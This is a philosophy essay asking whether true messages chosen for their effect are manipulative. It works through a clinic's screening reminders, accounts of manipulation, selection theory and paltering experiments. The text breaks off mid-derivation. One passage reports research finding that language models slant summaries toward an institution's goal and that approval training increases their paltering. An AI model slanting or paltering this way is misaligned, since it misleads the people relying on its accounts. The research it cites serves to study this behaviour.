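# Messages chosen for both accuracy and effect: when does selection for effect make them manipulative?

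## Why it might matter how a true message was chosen

Philosophers usually treat manipulation as a kind of influence distinct from both rational persuasion and coercion. The familiar examples involve an obvious wrong, such as a lie, a guilt trip or a threat to sulk. Messages that contain nothing false are harder to judge. Advertisers, charities, election campaigns and health services often write several versions of a message, discard the untrue ones, and send whichever of the rest works best on readers. Some philosophers hold that choosing words purely for their effect can make even a true message manipulative. If they are right, senders who care about both truth and effect need to know how much weight they can give to effect.

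An imaginary clinic wants its patients to come in for cancer screening. Its staff write eight drafts of a reminder. One explains in plain words what the test involves. Another says, truthfully, that most patients of the same age have already booked. A third tells the story of a patient whose cancer was found early by a routine test, and the others vary the opening line or the order of the facts. A doctor reads all eight and rejects two, one for overstating the benefit of screening and one for implying a false deadline. The clinic sends each of the remaining six to a few hundred patients, then sends everyone else the one that led to the most bookings. Suppose that is the draft about how many patients have already booked. Every sentence in it is true, and most of the people who book have good reason to.

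The eight drafts are the clinic's *pool*, the set from which it chooses one message. The doctor's reading is an *accuracy screen*, a pass-or-fail check that removes drafts she judges untrue or misleading. The clinic then uses the booking count as a score for *ranking*, which means ordering the surviving drafts by score and taking the top one. Because the score measures what patients do, the clinic is *selecting for effect*, or choosing a draft for what it expects the draft to make the audience believe, feel or do. The whole procedure is a *mixed process* because accuracy and effect both play a part in it.

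A second clinic might not test its reminders at all. A nurse there writes one, thinks it is a fair thing to tell people, and sends it. By coincidence, it matches the message that won the first clinic's test word for word, so patients of both clinics read the same true sentences. Anyone who faults only the first clinic must think that how a message was chosen matters.

### Judging a message by its history

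On a *process-based account*, whether a message is manipulative depends on how it was chosen. In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk offers such an account with two conditions. First, the manipulator uses some method to try to get someone to do, think or feel something. Second, the manipulator disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there are for doing, thinking or feeling it. Klenk first called such influence "careless", but later switched to "indifferent" because manipulators tend to be very careful about everything except revealing reasons.

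According to Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a method reveals a reason to someone if it makes her more likely to act as her reasons support, and to do so because she recognises those reasons. Arguments can do this, but so can pictures and displays of emotion. The story about the early diagnosis might therefore count as revealing a reason if it makes a patient recognise a risk she had been ignoring.

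This demand differs from a demand to care about the patient. Klenk points to parents and designers of benevolent nudges, who often care a great deal that the other person has good reason to do something but still pick whatever method gets it done. On his account, they manipulate. The clinic's doctors may believe that screening is good for the people on their list, but whether they manipulate depends on why they chose this wording. In another of Klenk's examples, a marketer who puts up a poster stating the actual benefits of a new medicine need not care about the ends of everyone who walks past to avoid manipulating them.

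The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes the philosopher Moti Gorin's similar definition of manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons". Gorin adds that influence can fail in this way without bypassing or subverting anyone's rationality. His working draft *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* illustrates tracking by contrasting two speakers. Someone who is honestly trying to persuade you, and who notices halfway through that her argument is unsound, will typically stop, even if you are nodding along. A manipulator has no such motive to stop, because he wanted only your agreement.

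Both philosophers give cases in which nothing is wrong with what the speaker says, yet the speaker still seems to manipulate. Klenk describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but finds that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins office. Gorin describes an employee, Carlos, who tells his boss Lucinda at a party that her reorganisation of the company was brilliant. Carlos believes this, but he would have said it even if he had thought her incompetent, because he has just had a bad performance review and wants her to like him.

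These cases make it plausible that a speaker's grounds can matter even when the words are true, but they do not show that the clinic's grounds matter. Carlos and the politician both hide their motives, and Gorin himself classes the flattery as deception about intentions. A sceptic can therefore accept both verdicts but attribute them to the concealment rather than to how the speaker chose the words. The clinic conceals much less. Patients who open a screening reminder would expect the clinic to want a booking, though few would guess that it had run a trial of six drafts.

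Any account of manipulation that depends on someone's intentions also fits the clinic poorly. The person who wrote the winning draft may have wanted only to inform, the doctor cared about truth, and the spreadsheet that picked the winner has no intentions. Klenk's solution is to look at function. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the example of websites that make a subscription hard to cancel. The design's function of locking users in explains why it exists, even if no individual intended it. An earlier post in the same series, *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), applies the idea to groups and automated systems. The booking count clearly has the function of raising bookings, so the clinic's procedure can fall under the account even if nobody on the staff meant to manipulate patients.

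The rival view is that how a message was chosen doesn't matter, only the message itself and how it works on its audience. Daniel Dennett took a similar view in a 2012 essay, arguing that influence is not manipulative so long as it involves the person's own rationality. *Why having one's rationality openly exploited might be considered manipulation* replies that many things an influencer can adjust will always affect which reasons a rational person ends up endorsing. Philosophers who define manipulation as hidden influence also look mainly at what the target notices. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, comes close to the rival view. Its definition centres on circumventing or degrading the target's capacity to reason, although it requires that the influencer do so deliberately. If the rival view is right, the two clinics must be judged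 alike. If the sentence about other patients works through herd instinct, both manipulate; if it works as evidence that screening is worth having, neither does. The question of how much selection for effect is too much arises only if a message's history matters, though history need not be the only thing that matters.

### Where the definitions run out

Even if it does matter how a message was chosen, neither definition settles the clinic's case, because Klenk and Gorin both use examples of people who care about a single thing. Carlos cares only about Lucinda's goodwill, and the politician does not care about the environment at all. Klenk also asks whether notifications from Headspace, a meditation app, are there to increase engagement no matter what or to show users that they have reasons to meditate. He considers them manipulative in the first case and innocent in the second. Neither case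 covers what is probably the most common kind of designer, one who wants engaged users but would also drop a notification that was no use to anyone.

Klenk's later wording supports two different verdicts on such people. In 2024, he writes that manipulators are "completely indifferent" to the way in which they reach their goal, and he illustrates this with YouTube's recommender system, which pursues its target without any constraint of this sort. Some paragraphs later, the test is whether the aim of revealing reasons plays a "decisive role" in the choice of means. If manipulation requires complete indifference, the clinic does not seem manipulative, provided that its accuracy screen reflects at least some concern for patients' reasons. The screen ruled out two drafts, one of which might have drawn the most bookings. If the concern has to be decisive, the answer is much less clear. The screen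 determined which six drafts could go out, and the booking count determined which of the six did. Klenk's phrase leaves unclear which of these two steps the test applies to.

Gorin's account of paternalistic manipulation comes closest to the clinic's case. A doctor believes that a procedure would benefit her patient and words the facts to make consent more likely. She is motivated by the patient's own good reasons, but in Gorin's definition she picks the wording exclusively for its power to bring about the decision. The clinic shares her motive but also ran a screen, so "exclusively" does not fit. Elsewhere in the draft, Gorin loosens the condition for manipulators without a benevolent motive, saying that they choose their method "exclusively (or at least disproportionately)" for its usefulness. "Disproportionately" might cover the clinic if the looser condition also applied to benevolent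 senders. But judging whether effect counted disproportionately requires some idea of how much it should count, which Gorin does not supply.

The doctor screens drafts for truth, but a true message can leave patients with no better grasp of their reasons than they had before. One could therefore deny that the screen shows any regard for patients' reasons in Klenk's sense, and conclude that the clinic is an ordinary indifferent influencer with a policy against lying. That conclusion seems too harsh if the doctor also rejects misleading drafts, since misled patients are badly placed to see what their reasons are. It would be harsher still if she rejected every draft that gave patients nothing relevant to their decision. So whether the clinic is indifferent depends partly on what its screen is for, and two clinics with identical booking trials could differ on this point.

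### Three complaints a patient might make

*Taint* here means any legitimacy a message loses because the sender chose it for its effect. The word covers at least three different complaints that a patient of the first clinic might make.

She might say that the clinic manipulated her. That claim answers what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the identification question, the question of which forms of influence are manipulative.

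Or she might say that the clinic did something wrong, at least to some degree. That belongs to the evaluation question, which asks when manipulation is immoral and why. An act can be manipulative without being immoral. In the encyclopedia's example, an FBI interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, and few people would say that he should have refrained. Klenk deliberately keeps moral judgement out of his definition and suspects that parents often manipulate young children permissibly. He also allows that the wrongness can be a matter of degree, even though an act either is manipulative or is not. So the clinic might manipulate its patients and do no wrong, or it might commit a slight wrong that the benefit of earlier diagnosis outweighs. Philosophers call the second kind of wrong *pro tanto*. It counts against the act even when outweighed, so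 the clinic would have a reason to switch to a less objectionable method if one worked as well.

Finally, she might make a complaint about evidence, that the message deserves less trust now that she knows how the clinic picked it. Gorin describes someone who plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months, and who spends those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments so that you will believe it. Gorin thinks it plausible that this person is manipulating you all along. Even so, discovering the plot gives you reason to rely less on the speaker's word, but an argument you have checked for yourself remains as good as it was. A patient relies quite heavily on the clinic's word, since she cannot verify that most people her age have booked and does not know what the other seven drafts said. She could therefore have grounds for caution even if the clinic neither manipulated nor wronged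 her.

Three answers to the question of amount have some appeal, and all concern manipulation and wrongness. Under a *but-for test*, one asks whether the clinic would have sent the same message if one factor had been absent. On a *proportional view*, taint grows with the share or amount of influence that effect had on the choice. Under *lexical priority*, effect may count only once the message fully satisfies the demands of accuracy. All three are ways to judge the clinic's conduct, but a patient wondering how far to believe the reminder would want to know the size of the pool and the quality of the screen.

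### Selecting for comprehension, for belief and for action

The right amount may depend on which effect the selection is for. The clinic counted bookings, but it could have scored the same six drafts in other ways.

The clinic might have given test readers a short quiz about the procedure and sent the draft that produced the best marks. Hardly anyone would object, although this too is selection for effect, since understanding is an effect that a message has on its reader. Klenk's definition suggests why the choice seems innocent. A reader who understands what the test involves and what it can detect is better placed to recognise her reasons, so choosing the clearest draft is very close to choosing the one that best reveals those reasons. Understanding also leaves the decision open. A patient may understand the whole reminder and still stay at home, and her quiz marks would count just as much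 towards the choice of draft.

Choosing a message for its effect on belief is a less clear case. Suppose the clinic surveyed its test readers and sent the draft that left most of them agreeing that screening is worthwhile. If the survey simply counted agreement, a draft that frightened a low-risk patient into overestimating her risk would score as well as one that informed a high-risk patient of hers. The survey would resemble the quiz if it instead gave a draft credit only for moving readers' estimates of their own risk closer to the true figure, whether up or down.

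When the clinic ranks messages by whether patients act on them, the scores don't show why anyone acted. The standard illustration is a surgeon who can describe an operation by its 90 per cent survival rate or its 10 per cent fatality rate. Both descriptions are true, and patients would probably do equally well on a quiz after hearing either one. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes some evidence that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the survival rate. A clinic that ranked messages by consent would pick that description, though it would have little reason to prefer either if it ranked them by comprehension.

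Defenders of such framing reply that the surgeon has to phrase it one way or the other, and that even if she gives both figures, one must come first. The clinic could likewise say that it has to send some draft. The encyclopedia responds with the example of a man on a packed subway car, where passengers cannot help jostling one another, who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The shove is not excused by the fact that some bumping is unavoidable. The analogy is a little unfair to the clinic, which is pushing people towards something that is probably good for them. But it still supports the narrower point that having to choose some wording does not by itself justify choosing it for its effect. The clinic could have chosen its draft in other ways, such as by using the quiz.

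A quiz can miss manipulation that lies in how information was selected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that even influence that only informs, or makes information easier to follow, may be manipulative in this way. Nutrition labels, for instance, might nudge shoppers to decide by health when they would otherwise have decided by taste. In Gorin's example, a researcher recruiting terminally ill patients correctly tells them that a new drug with serious side effects extends life for twice as long as their present one, but leaves out that this means two months instead of one. The patients understand what he has told them. Similarly, a reminder that explains the benefits of screening clearly but omits false alarms would do very well on a quiz that covers only benefits. Choosing the clearest draft is innocent to the extent that the questions, which someone at the clinic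 has to write, cover what a patient needs in order to decide.

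## Screening and ranking, and whether their order matters

Whichever effect the clinic scores, it still has to choose among many ways of combining that score with the doctor's verdict on accuracy. Suppose the clinic has six drafts for its next campaign. This time the doctor marks each one out of 100 for accuracy and sets a pass mark of 80. The clinic also knows from a trial how many of every 100 patients book after reading each draft. Draft A is a plain description of the test, and draft D is the one about how many patients have already booked.

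| Draft | Accuracy (out of 100) | Bookings per 100 patients | Passes at 80? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 10 | Yes |
| B | 90 | 14 | Yes |
| C | 86 | 21 | Yes |
| D | 81 | 24 | Yes |
| E | 70 | 30 | No |
| F | 60 | 35 | No |

The figures are invented so that each draft in the table brings in more bookings but is less accurate than the one above it. Real drafts may not involve this trade-off. If one draft were both the most accurate and the most effective, every procedure below would select it.

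| How the clinic chooses | What happens | Draft sent |
|---|---|---|
| Screen at 80, then take the most effective | A, B, C and D pass, and D has the most bookings | D |
| Go down the bookings ranking until a draft passes | F fails, E fails, D passes | D |
| Shortlist the two most effective, then take the more accurate | E beats F, 70 to 60 | E |
| Shortlist the four most effective, then take the most accurate | C beats D, E and F | C |
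| Add the two scores | C has 107, A 106, D 105, B 104, E 100, F 95 | C |
| Multiply bookings by three, then add | F has 165, E 160, D 153, C 149, B 132, A 126 | F |
| Take the most accurate | A has 96 | A |

So the same patients could receive any of five different messages, depending on which procedure the clinic used. In the last row, bookings would affect the choice only if two drafts tied on accuracy, or if the clinic treated close marks as ties.

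If the clinic adds the scores, the result depends on the units it happens to use. Accuracy marks and bookings measure different things, though the clinic counts both out of 100. If it counted bookings per 1,000 patients, the same addition would favour F. Adding also lets bookings make up for inaccuracy, which a screen never does. If F brought in 95 bookings instead of 35, it would easily have the highest total, but the doctor would still reject it.

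The two-draft shortlist has a different problem, because the earlier step throws out every accurate draft. Considering accuracy last then does little good, and the clinic still sends E, which falls ten marks short of a pass.

### Two orders with one result

On a process-based account, two of these procedures seem to deserve different verdicts. One clinic screens first, discarding whatever the doctor rejects and then taking the most effective draft left. Another ranks first, starting with the most effective draft and moving down the list only when the doctor refuses. The clinic that ranks first seems worse because it tries the most effective message first and treats the truth as an obstacle.

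Yet both clinics send D. They will agree on any pool of drafts, as long as the doctor applies the same check to each draft and no two drafts tie on bookings.

To see why, consider the draft at which the clinic that ranks first stops. That draft passed, or the clinic would have carried on. Every draft with more bookings failed, or the clinic would have stopped sooner. So it has the most bookings of all the drafts that pass, which makes it exactly the draft that the other clinic picks. (If nothing passes, neither clinic sends anything.) In notation, write a(x) for the accuracy of draft x, e(x) for its bookings, and "argmax" for the draft with the highest e among those that meet the condition:

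x = argmax { e(y) : a(y) ≥ 80 }  ⇔  a(x) ≥ 80, and a(y) < 80 for every y with e(y) > e(x)

The left side describes screening first. The right side describes the draft at which someone going down the ranking would stop.

People looking for a flat online screen and rank in either order. One person filters out everything above her budget and then sorts by size, while another sorts by size first and scrolls past the flats he can't afford. The difference in order doesn't suggest that he cares more about space than she does.

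This matters for process-based accounts because their tests mostly concern what a choice depends on. Gorin's honest persuader would stop if she found that her argument was unsound, whereas Carlos would have flattered Lucinda whatever he thought of her. Tests of this kind always give the same result for both clinics. Both would have sent C if the doctor had given D only 79, and both would have sent E if E had scored 80. The order of the steps therefore cannot by itself make the message manipulative.

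The order is weak evidence of what the clinic cares about most. It might reflect the clinic's priorities, but a clinic could also rank first to save the doctor's time, since she then reads three drafts instead of six.

The order can matter in other ways. If a clinic ranks the drafts by real bookings before anyone has checked them, it must try all six on patients, so some patients receive E or F. Those patients have a grievance about the draft they received, but not about how the clinic chose D.

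The proof also requires the doctor's check to be the same in both orders. A doctor who knows that a draft ranked first might read it more leniently and miss errors. Or she might have no fixed standard and simply reject the worst of the drafts she is shown. *Choice by Rejection* (2021), an economics paper, studies decision makers who work roughly like this, rejecting the lowest alternatives on one ranking and then choosing the best of the rest on another. Shown all six drafts, such a doctor would reject only F, and the clinic would send E. If the clinic showed her one draft at a time, she would have nothing to compare it with. The two orders agree only when she can judge each draft without looking at the others.

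### Which criterion chooses from what is left

When the clinic screens the six drafts for accuracy at 80, four remain, and it sends patients the most effective of them, D. When it instead shortlists the four most effective drafts, it sends the most accurate of those, C. Both procedures use both criteria and cut six drafts to four, but the results differ because the clinic makes the final choice by effect in the first and by accuracy in the second.

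These roles stay the same if the drafts are ranked by effect first and the doctor then checks them in order until one passes. She still accepts or rejects each draft without comparing its accuracy with that of the others, and bookings determine which of the drafts she would accept is used.

The result also depends on how many drafts the first criterion leaves for the second to choose from. Suppose the clinic shortlists some number of the most effective drafts and sends the most accurate of them. With a shortlist of one, it sends F. As the shortlist grows to six, the choice moves through E, D, C and B to A. Raising the pass mark from 60 to 96 in the screening procedure produces the same sequence. Neither screening for accuracy nor ranking by it, then, guarantees a particular balance between truth and effect. A clinic that picks the most accurate draft from a very short list may send a worse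 message than one that picks the most effective draft after a strict accuracy screen.

A shortlist of three gives D, so one clinic can pick D for its bookings while another picks it for its accuracy. A patient couldn't tell from the message which had happened. We can distinguish the clinics only by considering what they would do with slightly different drafts. Suppose the writer corrected E until it scored 80, without losing any bookings. The screening clinic would switch to E, but the clinic with the shortlist of three would stay with D because D would still be one mark more accurate.

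A fixed-length shortlist also has the odd effect that a draft nobody sends can change which draft goes out. With a shortlist of two, the clinic sends E. If someone deletes F, the shortlist becomes D and E, and the clinic sends D. If instead someone adds a wildly false seventh draft that brings in 50 bookings, the shortlist becomes that draft and F, and the clinic sends F, which is less accurate than E.

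These examples break a condition that the economist Amartya Sen called α, which requires that a winner still win after some of the losers withdraw. Vázquez Corte (2020), in *A Model of Choice with Minimal Compromise*, describes a gentler mixed process that also breaks it. The decision maker shortlists everything that ties for first place on one criterion, and if more than one alternative is left, a second criterion vetoes the worst of them. If the doctor only passes or fails drafts, then A, B, C and D tie for first place. Effect vetoes A, and the clinic may send B, C or D. Without A, effect would have vetoed B. *Normative properties of multi-criteria choice procedures and their superposition* (2016) checks 28 two-stage procedures and finds three that break α even though their second-stage rules satisfy it.

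Screening at a fixed mark and then ranking avoids this problem. D remains the most effective draft that passes, however many losing drafts are removed. The clinic also can't change the outcome by adding drafts below the mark, provided the doctor never passes one by mistake. The procedure may still be objectionable because it chooses among the passing drafts by their effect.

### What the clinic selected for

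In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober introduced a distinction that helps to separate the roles of the two criteria. The blog post *Does teleology hang on in Venice* quotes his summary of it, "'selection of' does not imply 'selection for'". His example is a toy that *From Toys to Games* describes as a stack of four platforms with holes that get narrower towards the bottom. Inside are balls of different sizes and colours. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, only green balls reach the bottom when the toy is shaken. This is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because a small red ball would have fallen just as far.

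When the clinic takes the most effective of the four drafts that passed, it selects for bookings but also gets the least accurate of the four. This is selection of inaccuracy, within the doctor's limit, although nobody selected for it and the staff may well regret it. In a different pool, the clearest draft might bring in the most bookings, and the clinic would then get a clear message without having tried to find one.

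That last case could give an indifferent sender a defence. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, says there is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, whereas selection of a trait requires only that organisms with it do better on average. Suppose that patients book *because* the draft is clear. Clarity then makes the draft win, so in Sober's sense there was selection for clarity, whatever the staff had in mind. The sender could say that the message went out because of a reason-revealing feature.

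I don't think a process-based account has to accept this defence, but the defence does show that "selected for effect" needs to be used carefully. Selecting messages by booking count would have favoured fear in the same way if fear had worked better. On Klenk's account, the sender is still indifferent, even in a year when a clear message brings in the most bookings.

The clinic's spreadsheet can select for bookings even though it has no aims. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued, against evolutionary biology, that claims about selection for a trait would need either a conscious chooser or general laws about which traits do better, and that nature has neither. Sober replies that causal facts are enough. He points out that Fodor himself accepts this for a sorting device with round holes, which passes round marbles because they are round, even if all the round ones are also red. Likewise, the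 spreadsheet sorts by the bookings column, so a draft moves up the list only because of its bookings.

Both criteria helped select D, so "Why did the clinic send D?" has no single answer. It helps to ask why the clinic sent D *rather than* a particular alternative. The answer is called a *contrastive explanation*. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, quotes a 1995 example from Sober. Sober's sweet tooth explains why a waiter puts a dessert in front of him, but not why the dessert is cake rather than ice cream.

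The clinic sent D rather than F because F failed the accuracy screen. Effect can't explain this choice, since F would have brought in eleven more bookings per 100 patients than D. The clinic chose D over A because D brings in fourteen more bookings. Accuracy can't explain that choice, because A also passes the screen and scores fifteen marks more than D. For the same reasons, accuracy explains the choice of D over E, and effect explains the choice of D over B and C.

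Klenk's phrase "decisive role" seemed to support two answers in the clinic's case because accuracy was decisive in rejecting F and effect was decisive in rejecting A. A patient who complains about how the clinic chose her reminder is presumably asking why it sent a line about other patients when it had A, a plain and more accurate description of the test, ready to send. The clinic chose the line because it gets more people to book. Rejecting F is to the clinic's credit, but it doesn't explain why the clinic rejected A.

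### Whether selection only picks

This may seem to overstate the role of selection. A member of staff wrote D before any patient read it, perhaps without thinking about bookings, and the trial then selected it unchanged. If a message manipulates people through its words, it is hard to see how selecting it unchanged could make it manipulative.

Philosophers of biology have debated a very similar question. In his 1984 book, Sober argued that natural selection does not explain why an individual organism has the traits it has. He compared selection to a rule that admits children to a classroom only if they can read at third-grade level. The rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but not why Sam, one of the children, can. Explaining Sam's ability requires looking at Sam's own history.

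Karen Neander objected that Sober had overlooked *cumulative* selection, in which each round builds on the results of earlier rounds. A complex trait takes shape over many rounds, so selection helps explain how the trait came to exist, and thereby why an individual has it. On her reading, Sober treated selection as a sieve that only removes things. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, agrees that the sieve is a poor picture of selection but doubts that Sober's argument relies on it.

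Sober's 1995 reply to Neander, which Birch reconstructs, uses a small family tree of organisms that each have one parent. An organism with trait G leaves two offspring, while one with the alternative trait B leaves none, because selection favours G. Sober accepts that selection explains these numbers. But if selection had favoured B, the two offspring would either still have inherited G from the same parent or never have existed, so in neither case would they have had B. As Helgeson puts the position, selection may explain why there is an organism with the trait rather than a *different* organism without it. On Sober's view, it can't explain why this *same* organism has the trait rather than lacking it.

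Even if Sober is right, his argument does not help the clinic much. The patient is asking why she got D rather than A, not how the line about other patients came to be in D. Sober agrees that selection can explain the first kind of fact, and the trial is the reason she received D, whoever wrote it.

The objection also assumes that the clinic runs a single trial. Many senders take the winning message, write variations on it, test those and repeat. If a reminder has four parts, such as an opening, a reason to come, a closing date and a sign-off, and each part has ten possible versions, there are 10,000 possible reminders. Testing ten different ones at random would give the clinic a one in a thousand chance of including the most effective one. The clinic could instead test ten openings and keep the best, then test ten reasons with that opening, and so on through the other two parts. It would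 then reach the most effective reminder after 40 test messages, provided that the effect of each part doesn't depend on the others.

In a case like this, selection only picks among messages within each round, but it shapes their content over the whole series. Neander said roughly the same about organisms. The person who worked on the last round wrote ten sign-offs and left everything else as it was, because the earlier trials had favoured it. Perhaps nobody on the staff would have thought of the finished message.

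A defender of Sober could insist that the answer to the same-individual question is still no, but messages differ from organisms in a relevant way. Helgeson notes that people usually judge whether someone in an imagined scenario is the same individual by tracing both back to a shared past. A runner can say that she might have finished a half-marathon if she had trained harder, because the imagined finisher and the actual runner were one person until the training diverged. Organisms at the ends of two different evolutionary histories have no such shared past, but the actual and imagined versions of a reminder that a clinic keeps revising do. The staff can trace the reminder back to, say, the second trial, and say that *this* reminder would have lost the line about other patients if the result had gone the other way. If, as someone might object, any change of wording makes it a new message,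 the question is again why patients received one message rather than another, and selection explains that too.

Birch thinks selection can explain an individual's traits even in biology. Following the philosopher Michael Strevens, he takes the most plausible story in which the individual has the alternative trait and asks what would have had to be different. For an insect that looks like a stick to have looked like a leaf instead, selection would have had to be different, since the actual pressures would have eliminated the forms in between. By the same method, earlier trials help to explain the wording of a much-revised reminder. Helgeson objects that Birch still needs a rule for when the leaf-like insect counts as the same insect. He also suggests that the two sides may be answering different questions, because many of Sober's critics seem to ask why an organism has its trait, not why it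 has that trait rather than another. If so, both sides could be right. This dispute doesn't affect the clinic's case, because its reminder has the continuity that the insect lacks.

Repeated rounds do make it harder for the patient to ask why she didn't get the plain description. Writers learn which messages win and which ones the doctor rejects, and they may start to write every message to score 81. After a few campaigns, the pool may no longer contain anything like A, and a patient who asked for the plain description would be told that nobody had written one.

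## What an accuracy check leaves open

The clinic's doctor scores each draft out of 100 for accuracy, but accuracy can mean several things. One doctor might look only for false sentences. Another might consider what patients will believe after reading the reminder, and reject drafts that the first would pass. The more drafts pass the check, the more the final choice depends on the booking count.

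"Accuracy" covers at least four standards. The weakest is *literal truth*, which requires only that every sentence in a message be true. A message gives a *true impression* if readers form true beliefs from it as a whole. It is *complete* if it contains everything they need to decide. It *reveals reasons*, in Klenk's sense, if it helps them recognise and act on the reasons they have.

A message can meet one of these standards and fail another. A nurse who tells a patient that a six-minute test takes five minutes says something false but doesn't mislead him about anything that matters. A leaflet can contain every relevant fact and still mislead through its order or tone. So a clinic that wants a stricter check has to add standards while keeping the weaker ones.

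### An operation and a screening test

The surgeon can describe an operation by its 90 per cent survival rate or its 10 per cent mortality rate. Suppose she knows that more patients agree to it when they hear the survival rate. Both descriptions are literally true, and both seem to give a true impression, since anyone who hears that 90 per cent survive can work out that 10 per cent don't. The survival rate may make the operation feel safe and the mortality rate may make it feel dangerous, but "safe" is so vague that a checker would struggle to call either impression false.

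Both descriptions omit what would happen without the operation. A patient weighing a 10 per cent risk of death needs to know whether the disease kills 5 per cent of untreated patients or 50. Once the surgeon adds this and gives both the survival and death rates for the operation, she has little left to choose except which of the two to give first.

If the surgeon has to reveal reasons, she can't simply pick the wording that gets more patients to consent. The chance of dying is a reason against the operation, and it is the same whether she gives the survival rate or the mortality rate. A patient who would agree after hearing one and refuse after hearing the other is responding to something besides that chance. The survival rate might still be the better choice if the mortality rate scares people out of an operation they have strong reason to want. But the surgeon would need evidence of this,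 and a higher consent rate isn't evidence, because consent would also rise if the wording suppressed a sensible fear.

The standards diverge more sharply in the screening case. Suppose the clinic tests 1,000 people, 10 of whom have cancer. The test flags 9 of those 10, but also 90 of the 990 healthy people. (These figures are invented.) The clinic's reminder reads "The test finds nine out of ten cancers" and doesn't mention false alarms.

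The reminder is literally true, but some readers will conclude from it that anyone with a positive result has a nine in ten chance of having cancer. The real chance is 9 in 99, or one in eleven. If many readers make this mistake, the reminder gives a false impression. The doctor can't find that out by rereading it, so she has to ask readers what they took it to mean.

Even if nobody makes the mistake, the reminder is incomplete, because some patients would weigh the worry of a false alarm against the benefit of an early diagnosis. The clinic could supply the missing information by adding the share of cancers that the test finds, the share of healthy people it correctly clears and the share of patients who have cancer. But few patients could work out from these numbers that ten out of every eleven positive results are false alarms. They are more likely to see why false alarms might matter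 to their decision if the reminder states that figure directly.

### Misleading people with true statements

In January 1998, the journalist Jim Lehrer asked President Bill Clinton about his relationship with Monica Lewinsky, and Clinton replied that "there is not a sexual relationship". The relationship had ended months earlier, so the present tense made his answer technically true. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) use this exchange in *Artful Paltering* to introduce *paltering*, which means actively using true statements to create a false impression. Paltering always passes a check for literal truth, so their experiments give some idea of how well such a check protects the audience.

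In one of them, 80 students each played a landowner. The land was worth $36–44 million for a residential development but over $60 million for a commercial one, and students earned more if they sold at a higher price. Each negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. Every buyer planned a commercial development. When the students asked about this, some buyers told the truth and others lied and said they would build homes. The rest paltered, saying things such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

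| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price sellers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.64 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.46 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.23 million |

Paltering lowered the price about 85 per cent as much as lying did, and the difference was not statistically significant. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. But prices were far lower under either kind of deception than when buyers told the truth. A rule against false statements would have helped these sellers little if their buyers had switched from lying to paltering.

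People who palter also tend to judge it less harshly than their targets do. In an online experiment with 258 participants, some imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start and answering a buyer's question about engine problems by saying how smoothly it drove. They rated their own ethics at 3.42 out of 7 on average, while participants who imagined being the buyer gave the seller 2.49. A clinic that checks its own drafts might be similarly tempted to accept statements that are only literally true.

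In a survey of 184 executives, 52 per cent said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, while 21 per cent admitted to lying that often. After questions arose about the data in other papers by one of the researchers, Francesca Gino, her co-authors recorded who had collected the data in their work with her. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors on this research report that she took part in data collection only for this survey, and the fourth doesn't know.

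FORRT's online atlas of replications lists no repeat of the negotiation over land. Its entry *Artful paltering* includes only one replication, from 2023, of a different finding, that people rate palterers and liars as about equally unethical once they learn the truth. The replication also found no significant difference, but this is fairly weak evidence that there is none.

Language models can also slant a message without leaving anything out. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave models 160 scenarios, each with three facts for a decision and three against. The models summarised the same six facts twice, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with a goal such as raising enrolment. When given the goal, all 12 model configurations put favourable facts earlier and used more favourable wording, for instance by describing a cost as "just $8,900". The goal hardly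 affected which facts they included. The largest shift in any configuration was equivalent to about one fact in every eleven summaries.

Summaries like these could pass a check for literal truth and usually one for completeness. It is less clear whether they would give readers a false impression, because the researchers scored the texts, using a language model to judge the wording, but didn't test what readers believed.

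*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training models on human approval, a form of selection for effect, made paltering more frequent and more harmful. The study trained only small models that are now several generations old. It also suggests that a stricter check would be hard to apply. People who labeled responses for paltering and three related faults, such as vague qualifiers, agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. A doctor and a careful colleague may therefore disagree about whether a message misleads, even after looking up whether each sentence in it is true.

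### An honest report of a slanted investigation

A sender can also select for effect before there is a message to check, by choosing what to find out. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least one half.

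The law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome of his investigation honestly. But he decides which witnesses to summon, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts. The judge knows what investigation the prosecutor chose, and that he chose it to get convictions.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because a 30 per cent chance of guilt is less than one half. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 people it incriminates are guilty, so the judge puts each one's probability of guilt at one half and convicts all 60. She acquits the other 40, who she knows are innocent.

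To see why he can't do better, let q be the share of innocent defendants whom the investigation incriminates. The judge convicts them only if

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q) ≥ 1/2, which means q ≤ 3/7

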